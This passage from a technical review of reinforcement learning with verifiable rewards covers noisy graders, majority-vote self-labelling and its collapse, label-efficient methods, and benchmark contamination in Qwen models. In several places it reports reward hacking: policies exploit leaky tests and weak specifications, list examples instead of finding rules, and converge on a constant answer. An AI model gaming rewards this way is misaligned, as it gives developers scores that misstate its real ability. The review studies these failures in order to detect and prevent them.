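| Correct the reference answers (Zhu and Kang) | 5.7 to 12.1 points on database tasks | At least two people for each correction |
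| Have a small model recheck rejected answers (Xu and colleagues) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step; its false-positive rate is unknown |
| Use a hybrid grader (Huang and colleagues) | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Adjust rewards for known error rates (Cai and colleagues) | 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders | A second check on about 10% of rejections |
| Retrain the grader on known exploits | Prevented all eight collapses | New exploits still succeeded 9% to 31% of the time |

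The benefits are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but most have been small when the original grader already worked fairly well. Gupta and Joshi mention a test in which xVerify was much more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

Changing the training algorithm did not make up for errors in the training data in Zhu and Kang's experiments. With half of the reference answers wrong, they tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including DAPO and the correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. None improved on GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. On BIRD, models trained with Cai and colleagues' method scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected tasks.

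The correction failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every task, but here the grader was reliable on half of the tasks and rejected every correct response on the other half. The rewards on the first half needed no correction. Correcting those on the second half would have required detecting that the reference answers were wrong, which is impossible from an average error rate.

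Older methods for learning from mislabelled data do not transfer easily to RLVR either. In image classification, labels come from a fixed list of categories, so a researcher can estimate how often people label a cat as a dog and adjust for it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that wrong answers in RLVR have no fixed list. A mathematics problem can have any number of wrong answers, so a researcher cannot list them all and estimate how often each occurs. Another common method keeps the examples that a model fits most easily, on the assumption that their labels are correct. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model fitted its own mistakes more easily than the correct answers, so this method could have kept the tasks with wrong answers.

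Checking tasks before training is more promising. For the leaky code tests, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task, then measured the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the additional ones. This measure predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the rewarded false positives.

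The audit needs only 4,000 programs for 250 tasks, but it also requires a stricter set of tests to compare against. A developer without one would have to write it, and those tests may be faulty too. The better tests mainly made the training reward more accurate and hardly improved the trained models.

Tan had to discard many more tasks after finding that models were exploiting weak formal specifications. Some specifications required too little, and others contained the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the written problem, and for how much of the solution the specification revealed. Of 2,334 tasks in a larger collection, 1,149 (about half) passed the filter.

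Rewards were much harder to earn on the filtered tasks. In the first run on them, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end, compared with a peak of 0.581 before filtering. Tan then trained a larger model, giving it up to four attempts per task and showing it the checking software's error messages after each failure. Tan describes the result as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% came from a model with 7 billion parameters and the 31.1% from one with 30 billion. A fairer comparison is 5.4% to 31.1%, since the larger model solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before this training.

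Retraining a grader on known exploits can prevent a collapse but doesn't make the grader secure. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining reduced the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found replies that the retrained graders wrongly accepted, and a stronger policy might find them too. So developers still need an independent check during training, like the GPT-4o regrading that exposed the problem in Huang and colleagues' runs. Regrading 1,000 responses at a checkpoint takes far fewer calls to the stronger model than grading every rollout, but it detects the problem only after the policy has begun to exploit the flaw.

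## Training experiments: few or no labelled answers

Correct reference answers are expensive and wrong ones harm training, so several research groups have tried to train models with very few reference answers or none. Some of these attempts did reduce labelling costs, but using a model's own answers as the reference can work in a short training run and still ruin a longer one.

### Voting on the answer

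*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own most common answer to each question as the label. The policy writes 64 responses, and a program extracts their final answers and finds the most frequent one. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the responses. The next time the question comes up, the program recomputes the label from the updated policy's new responses.

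TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) gets its name from training a model on questions from the benchmark later used to evaluate it. Training never uses the benchmark's answers, but the model's scores aren't comparable with those of models that weren't trained on the questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. These results are the least trustworthy, because Qwen's pretraining data may have included old benchmark questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.4 points on AIME and 15.1 on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, none of the six models tested gained more than 4.9 points.

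At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and of 64 responses, ten end in 17, four end in 12, and the other 50 give scattered wrong answers. The vote picks 17, so the ten responses with that answer are wrongly rewarded and the four correct ones wrongly get nothing. The other 50 correctly get nothing, so 78% of the rewards are right although the label is wrong. The untrained model's answers were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of its responses.

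The 92% reward accuracy is only modestly higher than a grader would get by rejecting every response. The model solved about 13% of the questions per attempt, so such a grader would have been right about 87% of the time, but the policy would have learned nothing from it. In the example, every rewarded response is wrong and $J$ is about −0.17. Reward accuracy therefore can't explain why the policy improved, let alone why its average response after training was more accurate than its original votes.

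### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. GRPO sums the contributions of all the prompts in a batch and updates parameters that every prompt shares. In the paper's measurements, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if the errors on many prompts push the parameters in the same direction.

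If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch. The correct signal has a shared direction, so it grows roughly in proportion to $B$ in batches of more than about 50 prompts. The relative error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 prompts, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

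Wilson and colleagues also added errors to correct rewards. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update. When they instead flipped 20% using a rule that penalized long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones, the cosine between the resulting direction and the correct one fell from 1 to 0.29. At 31%, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

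The training runs lasted only about 20 steps. On MATH-500, training on majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, nearly as much as training on true answers did (26.2). But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Voted labels mostly taught the policy to give its most common answer more consistently, while true answers more often changed which answer was most common. The errors also accumulated from step to step slightly faster than unrelated errors would. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the lack of a formal account of when such labels are reliable makes it harder to design better methods.

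### Collapse in longer runs

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems, using votes as labels. At first the model did at least as well as one trained on true answers. Then the reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark scores fell. They tuned four settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

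Their analysis shows how voting entrenches an answer. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for drifting from the policy before the update. If training fully optimized the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer's probability would rise from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%, whether or not the answer is right. In practice, each update raises the probability by less than this.

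This process alone would leave the policy right wherever its first majority vote was right. The collapse goes further because the policy can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a response whose reasoning steps are correct but whose final answer is 0. If all rollouts end in 0, they agree and earn the full reward. Their advantages are then all zero, so the reward does nothing to move the policy away from that answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which proposed much the same method as TTRL, predicted that it would work as long as the majority answer was better than a typical response. That condition fails when the policy always answers 0, because the majority answer and the typical response are then the same.

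Rewarding a model's confidence instead of its votes causes other problems. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole response, the policy wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty per token led to repetitive text. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that confidence rewards collapsed in every setting they tried, and that voting helped only Qwen models specialized in mathematics.

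Collapse is less likely with small training sets. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems but always saw one with 512 or more. Scores rose even after training on 32 problems whose votes were almost all wrong. They suspect that the policy memorizes a few answers without changing much else. This may be why TTRL could make 80 passes through the 30 AIME questions without collapsing. These results also mean that voting fails on large sets of questions without answers, where developers would most want to use it.

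Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting before collapsing also gained more from RLVR with true answers. A developer could therefore use the time to collapse as a test for choosing a model before buying any answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers.

### Buying the most useful answers

Wrong votes are the main cause of the collapse. When Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, removed the tasks with wrong votes from each batch, training stayed stable. Removing them requires knowing the true answers, so they developed CARE, which obtains true answers for only part of each batch, choosing the tasks where they are likely to matter most.

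CARE values an answer by how much it would change the advantages. In one of their examples, two of eight rollouts answer 3, one answers 6, and the other five give different answers or none. The vote picks 3, but the true answer is 6. The vote gives the two rollouts that answer 3 an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The true answer gives the single correct rollout +2.65 and the others −0.38. The value of buying the answer is the distance between these two lists:

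$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8} (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2} \approx 4.41,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage under the true answer and $\tilde A_i$ the advantage under the vote. If the vote is right, $s$ is zero. If no rollout is correct, all the true advantages are zero and $s$ is 2.83. The maximum, 5.66, occurs when the vote is wrong and every rollout outside the majority is correct. CARE therefore favours tasks that the policy usually gets wrong but sometimes solves.

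Because $s$ depends on the true answer, CARE has to estimate $s$ before buying the answer. It uses two small neural networks, trained on the answers bought so far, that take in the policy's internal activations, the response lengths and the vote split. One network estimates whether the majority vote is right, and for most models CARE keeps the votes on the most reliable quarter of the batch. For the remaining tasks, the other network estimates how many minority responses are correct, which is enough to calculate the expected $s$. CARE then buys the most valuable answers, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the other tasks.

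The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| CARE with a 20% budget | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
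| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

On the Qwen models, CARE achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement from full labelling. With a 40% budget, it matched full labelling on the smallest model. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, Qwen3 8B scored 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all the answers. With votes and answers bought for randomly chosen questions, it scored 10.5%, which is lower than before training.

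These comparisons understate how well random choice can work, because the models that used it also trained on many wrong votes. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers, random choice and the other selection rules improved, though CARE still beat most of them on the Qwen models in mathematics. A developer without such a method could therefore get part of the benefit by buying answers to randomly chosen questions and training only on those.

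At $9 to $20 per competition problem, answers to all 17,398 training problems would cost between $157,000 and $348,000. Answers to a fifth of the problems would cost $31,000 to $70,000, or up to twice as much if CARE chose different problems on its second pass through the data. Waiting for the answers would be a larger obstacle than paying for them. Wang and colleagues already had the answers, and a training step for the 4-billion-parameter model took about two and a half minutes. If each step had to wait 12 minutes for experts to solve the chosen problems, the run would take about 130 hours instead of 22.

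A developer can avoid the wait by buying the answers in advance. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GeoMin, a method that starts with answers to 10% of the tasks. It compares the policy's internal activations on unlabelled tasks with those on correct and incorrect responses to the labelled ones, and trains only on votes that look reliable. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 47.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with GeoMin, compared with 46.7% when it was trained with answers to every task. The difference is too small to show that fewer answers are better, but the answers to the other 90% of tasks added little in this setting.

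They also tried the method on a business task, assigning credit limits to loan applicants, with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. They set the result from the labelled cases alone at 100 and did not publish the underlying accuracy. Adding the unlabelled cases with unfiltered votes lowered the result to 97, while GeoMin, which filters the votes, raised it to 114.

### Repeating a handful of tasks

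A developer can also train repeatedly on a few labelled answers. Rahman and colleagues compared training on eight tasks with training on up to 2,048. Each step used 64 prompts, so with eight tasks, each task appeared eight times per step. They called the reward saturated once it reached 99% of its highest value. The table shows gains on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Model | Steps to saturation on eight maths tasks | Gain by then | Best further gain | Gain from eight science tasks |
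|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 7.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on each task about 2,400 times by saturation. Repetition stopped helping soon afterwards because the policy solved the tasks nearly every time, leaving few groups with both right and wrong answers to learn from. For the Qwen models, larger sets gave almost the same results in mathematics and science. Llama needed at least 512 tasks. With only eight, it quickly learned to produce the right answers, but its reasoning often did not support them.

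Training on eight science tasks raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score as much as training on eight mathematics tasks did. The training therefore probably brought out skills the model already had, or taught it to present its answers properly, rather than teaching it new mathematics. Memorized questions may also have contributed, since this was a Qwen model tested on an old benchmark.

Training on a single example can produce sizeable gains, according to a 2025 study cited by Rahman et al. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems in separate runs, rewarding confidence instead of correctness. In 22 runs, the model only became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. But when they trained it separately on each of six problems where it was confidently wrong, it began to solve two other problems that it had previously failed. The wrong answers can't have taught it how to solve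 those two problems, so this again suggests that it already had the ability.

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, after which training on eight tasks raised its benchmark scores. The gains were larger when they had also pretrained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the detailed reasoning didn't work. The method therefore still needs data, but at an earlier stage, where a stronger model can supply the solutions.

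Yang and colleagues also tested a less drastic reduction, keeping about 310 carefully selected tasks from a set of 2,380 instruction-following tasks. Training took about 110 steps instead of 300, and scores on four benchmarks ranged from 0.3% lower to 6.7% higher than with all the tasks. This subset was the best of three, so the result may be partly due to chance.

### Tasks generated by programs

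A program can also generate tasks and their answers together. Reasoning Gym, a public library, contains generators for many kinds of puzzle, each with its own checker. In Largest Island, for example, the program fills a grid with land and water and counts the squares in the largest connected piece of land. The resulting answer is exact, and generating more puzzles costs almost nothing.

Developers can generate an unlimited number of puzzles, but they have to adjust the difficulty for each model to make the puzzles useful for training. Rahman and colleagues used Reasoning Gym puzzles about grids and networks. Their models with up to 3 billion parameters failed all 16 attempts, so the puzzles gave no training signal. After the researchers removed puzzles that were too easy or too hard, the largest training sets had 882 puzzles for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 256 for Llama-3.1-8B.

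Training transfers well to harder puzzles of the same kind. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with true answers on logic puzzles with three to seven people, and its score on puzzles with eight people rose from 3.6% to 84.6%.

The effect of puzzle training on other subjects is harder to interpret. Training on eight Reasoning Gym puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.0 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9.1. Llama gained only 1.8 points on the puzzle task itself, Largest Island, so its improvement in mathematics can't simply reflect skill at the puzzles. Using more puzzles did not help. When the eight-puzzle run saturated, Qwen's average on benchmarks from other subjects was 3.7 points lower with 882 puzzles than with eight, and Llama's was the same with 256 as with eight. In the Golden Goose experiments, which started from a model that had already had long RLVR training, program-generated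 puzzles barely improved the science score. Puzzles may bring out existing skills in a model that hasn't had RLVR training, but they contain no chemistry or biology for it to learn.

Models can also learn shortcuts when the answers are exact. Gupta and Joshi describe logic tasks in which a model should find a general rule that separates two groups of examples. The checker tested only whether each example ended up in the right group. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the examples instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

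## Memory tests: benchmark questions in pretraining data

Many of the label-saving methods worked best on Alibaba's Qwen models and on mathematics benchmarks that had been on the web for years. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to distrust such results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, deciding each reward by coin flip, and the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. The table compares this gain with the gains from other rewards, in percentage points.

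| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang later showed that some of the "wrong" answers were right, but such errors cannot explain the coin-flip result. The coin flip ignores correctness, so if most of the rewarded rollouts were correct, most of the unrewarded ones would be too. Because GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of its group, the average advantage is zero for both correct and incorrect rollouts.

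The gains depended on the model and the benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with rewards based on the correct answer. On AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Both patterns would make sense if Qwen's pretraining data contained the older benchmarks.

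### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen's training data included benchmark questions in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave a model the beginning of a question, without instructions, and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. A model that wasn't trained on the question may write a sensible ending, but it is unlikely to write the original one.

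One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. The answer is 7, because $n$ can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B generated the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors, added multiple-choice options and selected one. The opening words don't hint at $2^{24}$, so Qwen had almost certainly memorized the question.

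The next table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when it saw the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

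AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5, and neither Qwen model could complete any question from them. A general ability to predict how math questions end would have helped on these benchmarks too.

The models had also learned answers to benchmark questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question. It solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given the full text and four when given 40% of each problem. On AIME 2025, it solved five problems when given the full text and none when given 40%.

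Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% with Llama3.1-8B's 2.4%, but that comparison is weak because this Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of complete questions and 15.0% of those cut at 60%. This may mean that a model can guess some answers from part of a question, or that Llama had memorized a few as well.

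### Newly generated arithmetic

If memory explains the gains from random rewards, they should disappear on questions that nobody has published. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

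$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2,$$

which comes to about 8586.0004.

A policy would almost never match so many decimals exactly, so Wu and colleagues replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a graded one. For an answer $a$ and a reference answer $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

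where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the problem above, an answer of 8586 would earn 0.9998 and an answer of 8500 would earn 0.495.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and with inverted rewards the model quickly collapsed. Spurious rewards did produce small gains on five-step problems, which they attributed to the model learning the answer format, but these gains faded on ten-step problems.

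The result fits the memory explanation, but the experiment changed other things besides the novelty of the questions. Long decimal calculations need different skills from competition problems, and only the correct reward used a graded scale. A cleaner test would compare old and new competition problems of the same difficulty. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 comes close, though each has only 30 problems.

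### Looking for the memory inside the model

A model that had memorized the answers should have scored well before any reinforcement learning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied why Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't. They compared it with copies that had been through spurious training, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a text. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, it is

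$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

During training with spurious rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. The model became more certain of these answers but worse at predicting text in general. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

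Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before spurious training and right afterwards. They traced this change mainly to layers 18 to 20 of 28 by copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time. They suggest that these layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and that the following layers adapt to the signal. Restoring the original feed-forward weights in the three layers lowered accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, but hardly changed accuracy on questions the model had always solved.

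The original model scored 78% on the leaked questions, so restoring three layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. That score also makes the label "leaked" doubtful, because the original model was supposed to have got these questions wrong. The classification probably depends on the prompt or on chance, and some of the questions may simply be ones the model solves on some attempts.

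Yan and colleagues also built an audit from this finding. A small classifier uses the activity in layer 19 to flag prompts that resemble leaked questions, and the audit then halves the activity of 50 neurons for those prompts only. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions on which the model had improved, but none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 from LiveMathBench, so it separates old benchmarks from new ones well. With the audit applied, the model failed 19 of the 128 questions, which links only about 15% of the improvements to this shortcut. The others may rely on memory elsewhere in the network, or on something other than memory.

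The findings for Qwen3-8B are mixed, which matters because many later experiments with few labels used Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B could complete old benchmark questions, and its scores rose sharply under spurious rewards. A measure of how much each layer's feed-forward weights affect the output also peaked at layer 33 and then declined, much as it had around layer 21 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But training improved Qwen3-8B's completions less than it had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and copying activity between layers recovered little accuracy, as in Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B is also contaminated but that spurious training activates its memory less. Results on Qwen3 models therefore deserve some suspicion, though less than results on Qwen2.5-Math.

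### Clipping, output format and model strength

Memory alone doesn't explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues point to the clipping in GRPO, which favours tokens that the model already gave a very high probability. An example from Wu and colleagues shows how this could work. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.85 when the policy generated the rollouts, and the clipping limit is 0.2, so that clipping takes effect below 0.68 and above 1.02. Between these limits, random rewards push the probability up as often as down. Below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but not increases, so the probability tends to recover. The reverse would happen above 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1. For a token that started at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects balance.

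When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain in 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved greatly by chance, so clipping can't be the only cause. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 version, they present clipping as the explanation and add that gains from random rewards need not reflect any real improvement in ability.

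The habit they studied most closely was writing solutions as Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for less than half of the actual gain. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The coding habit may therefore explain between 10 and 15 points of the 21-point gain.

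This explanation overlaps with contamination. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen kept its accuracy when the numbers in well-known questions changed, which a model reciting stored answers could not do. But it stopped writing code when the same questions were set in a different story, so its use of code seems to depend on familiar wording. Pretraining on many worked solutions written in code for benchmark questions would explain both observations.

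Part of the gain reflects how the untrained model was prompted. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard text and markers around a question, and 72.2% without it. Compared with 72.2%, coin-flip rewards produced no gain, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to about 6. These comparisons are rough because the two papers' test settings differ a little. Shao and colleagues also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, raise the same problem with baselines in several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

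Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) emphasize the strength of the model in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A strong model produces fewer wrong rollouts for a coin flip to reward by accident, so random rewards do less damage. They find that clipping makes a model more certain of its outputs but that greater certainty is not enough to improve it, and they argue that spurious rewards can help beyond contaminated settings. They trained on problems from datasets that Qwen2.5-Math's developers do not list among their sources, but a model can be contaminated with the benchmark even if the RLVR problems are new to it. They also note that Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination because the training and test parts of MATH, the source of MATH-500, are very similar.

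Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations. Clipping can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which in a contaminated model include reciting answers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen gave consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers even before reinforcement learning. In ten-step arithmetic, the probabilities varied more and 0.5 was a typical value, where clipping does not consistently push probabilities up or down.

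### Models with open pretraining data

Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark questions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data behind its OLMo models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a control experiment in which the developers trained the base model with random rewards. They reasoned that if the pretraining data overlapped heavily with the benchmarks, this training would bring out memorized solutions. The benchmark scores did not improve, which the developers took as a sign that they had successfully removed the test questions.

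However, random rewards are an unreliable test for contamination because they can also improve a model on questions it has never seen. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. They gave each checkpoint 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated GSM8K-style arithmetic problems.

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random ones added 4.3. The developers then began mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data closer to the tasks they cared about. Five billion tokens into this stage, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

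The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have gained little or nothing on average. Mao and colleagues tested 12 mid-training checkpoints, where the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to improve a model. The gains that did occur can't come from memorized questions, but they may depend on similar problems in the mid-training data.

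Mao and colleagues also tested whether the strength of the model explains the gains. They stored rollouts from the last checkpoint before mid-training and the first one after it began, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set of rollouts. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With the later checkpoint's rollouts, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Both checkpoints were trained on the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, so the number of mistakes can't explain the difference in their gains.

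In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the final number in a fixed format. They again assigned rewards at random. The best of 32 runs raised a later mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Because this training included no real questions, leaked or otherwise, the random rewards most likely made an existing skill easier to use. The instruction may have helped by prompting the right kind of response.

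Random rewards also produced large gains in OLMo-3-7B late in mid-training, although such rewards had not improved Olmo 3's benchmark scores. A gain from random rewards therefore doesn't prove contamination. The absence of a gain is weak evidence against contamination, because random rewards often fail even when the model has a skill to bring out.

### Unequal attempts are a separate problem

Comparing two models on new questions can still mislead if one gets more attempts or better settings. Tu and colleagues examined contamination and test settings separately.

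To test for contamination, Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question and counted correct answers. Three Qwen models answered between 58% and 60% of the MATH-500 questions but at most 3.3% of those from AIME 2025. A Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none from AIME 2025. They repeated the test with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to find out whether Qwen models are simply good at completing text. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of these questions exactly, the Llama model 19.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%, so the Qwen models had no general advantage in completing text. Tu and colleagues concede that mathematics problems may be easier to complete than factual questions because they are more formulaic.

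In the other exercise, they retested published RLVR models under uniform settings and averaged the results of 32 attempts per question. The table shows five of the 14 comparisons, in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
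| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

Eight of the 14 published scores were higher than the retested scores and six were lower. The published scores were 2.2 points higher on average, or 1.1 without Open-RS3. The number of attempts is only one reason for the differences, since prompts, benchmark versions and scoring rules also varied. Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by three to five points.

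These retests compare two measurements of the same trained model, so they don't show how much RLVR improved it. They also don't correct for contamination, because a memorized answer can raise the score on every attempt. A fair comparison therefore needs new questions as well as an equal number of attempts.

### What memory tests miss

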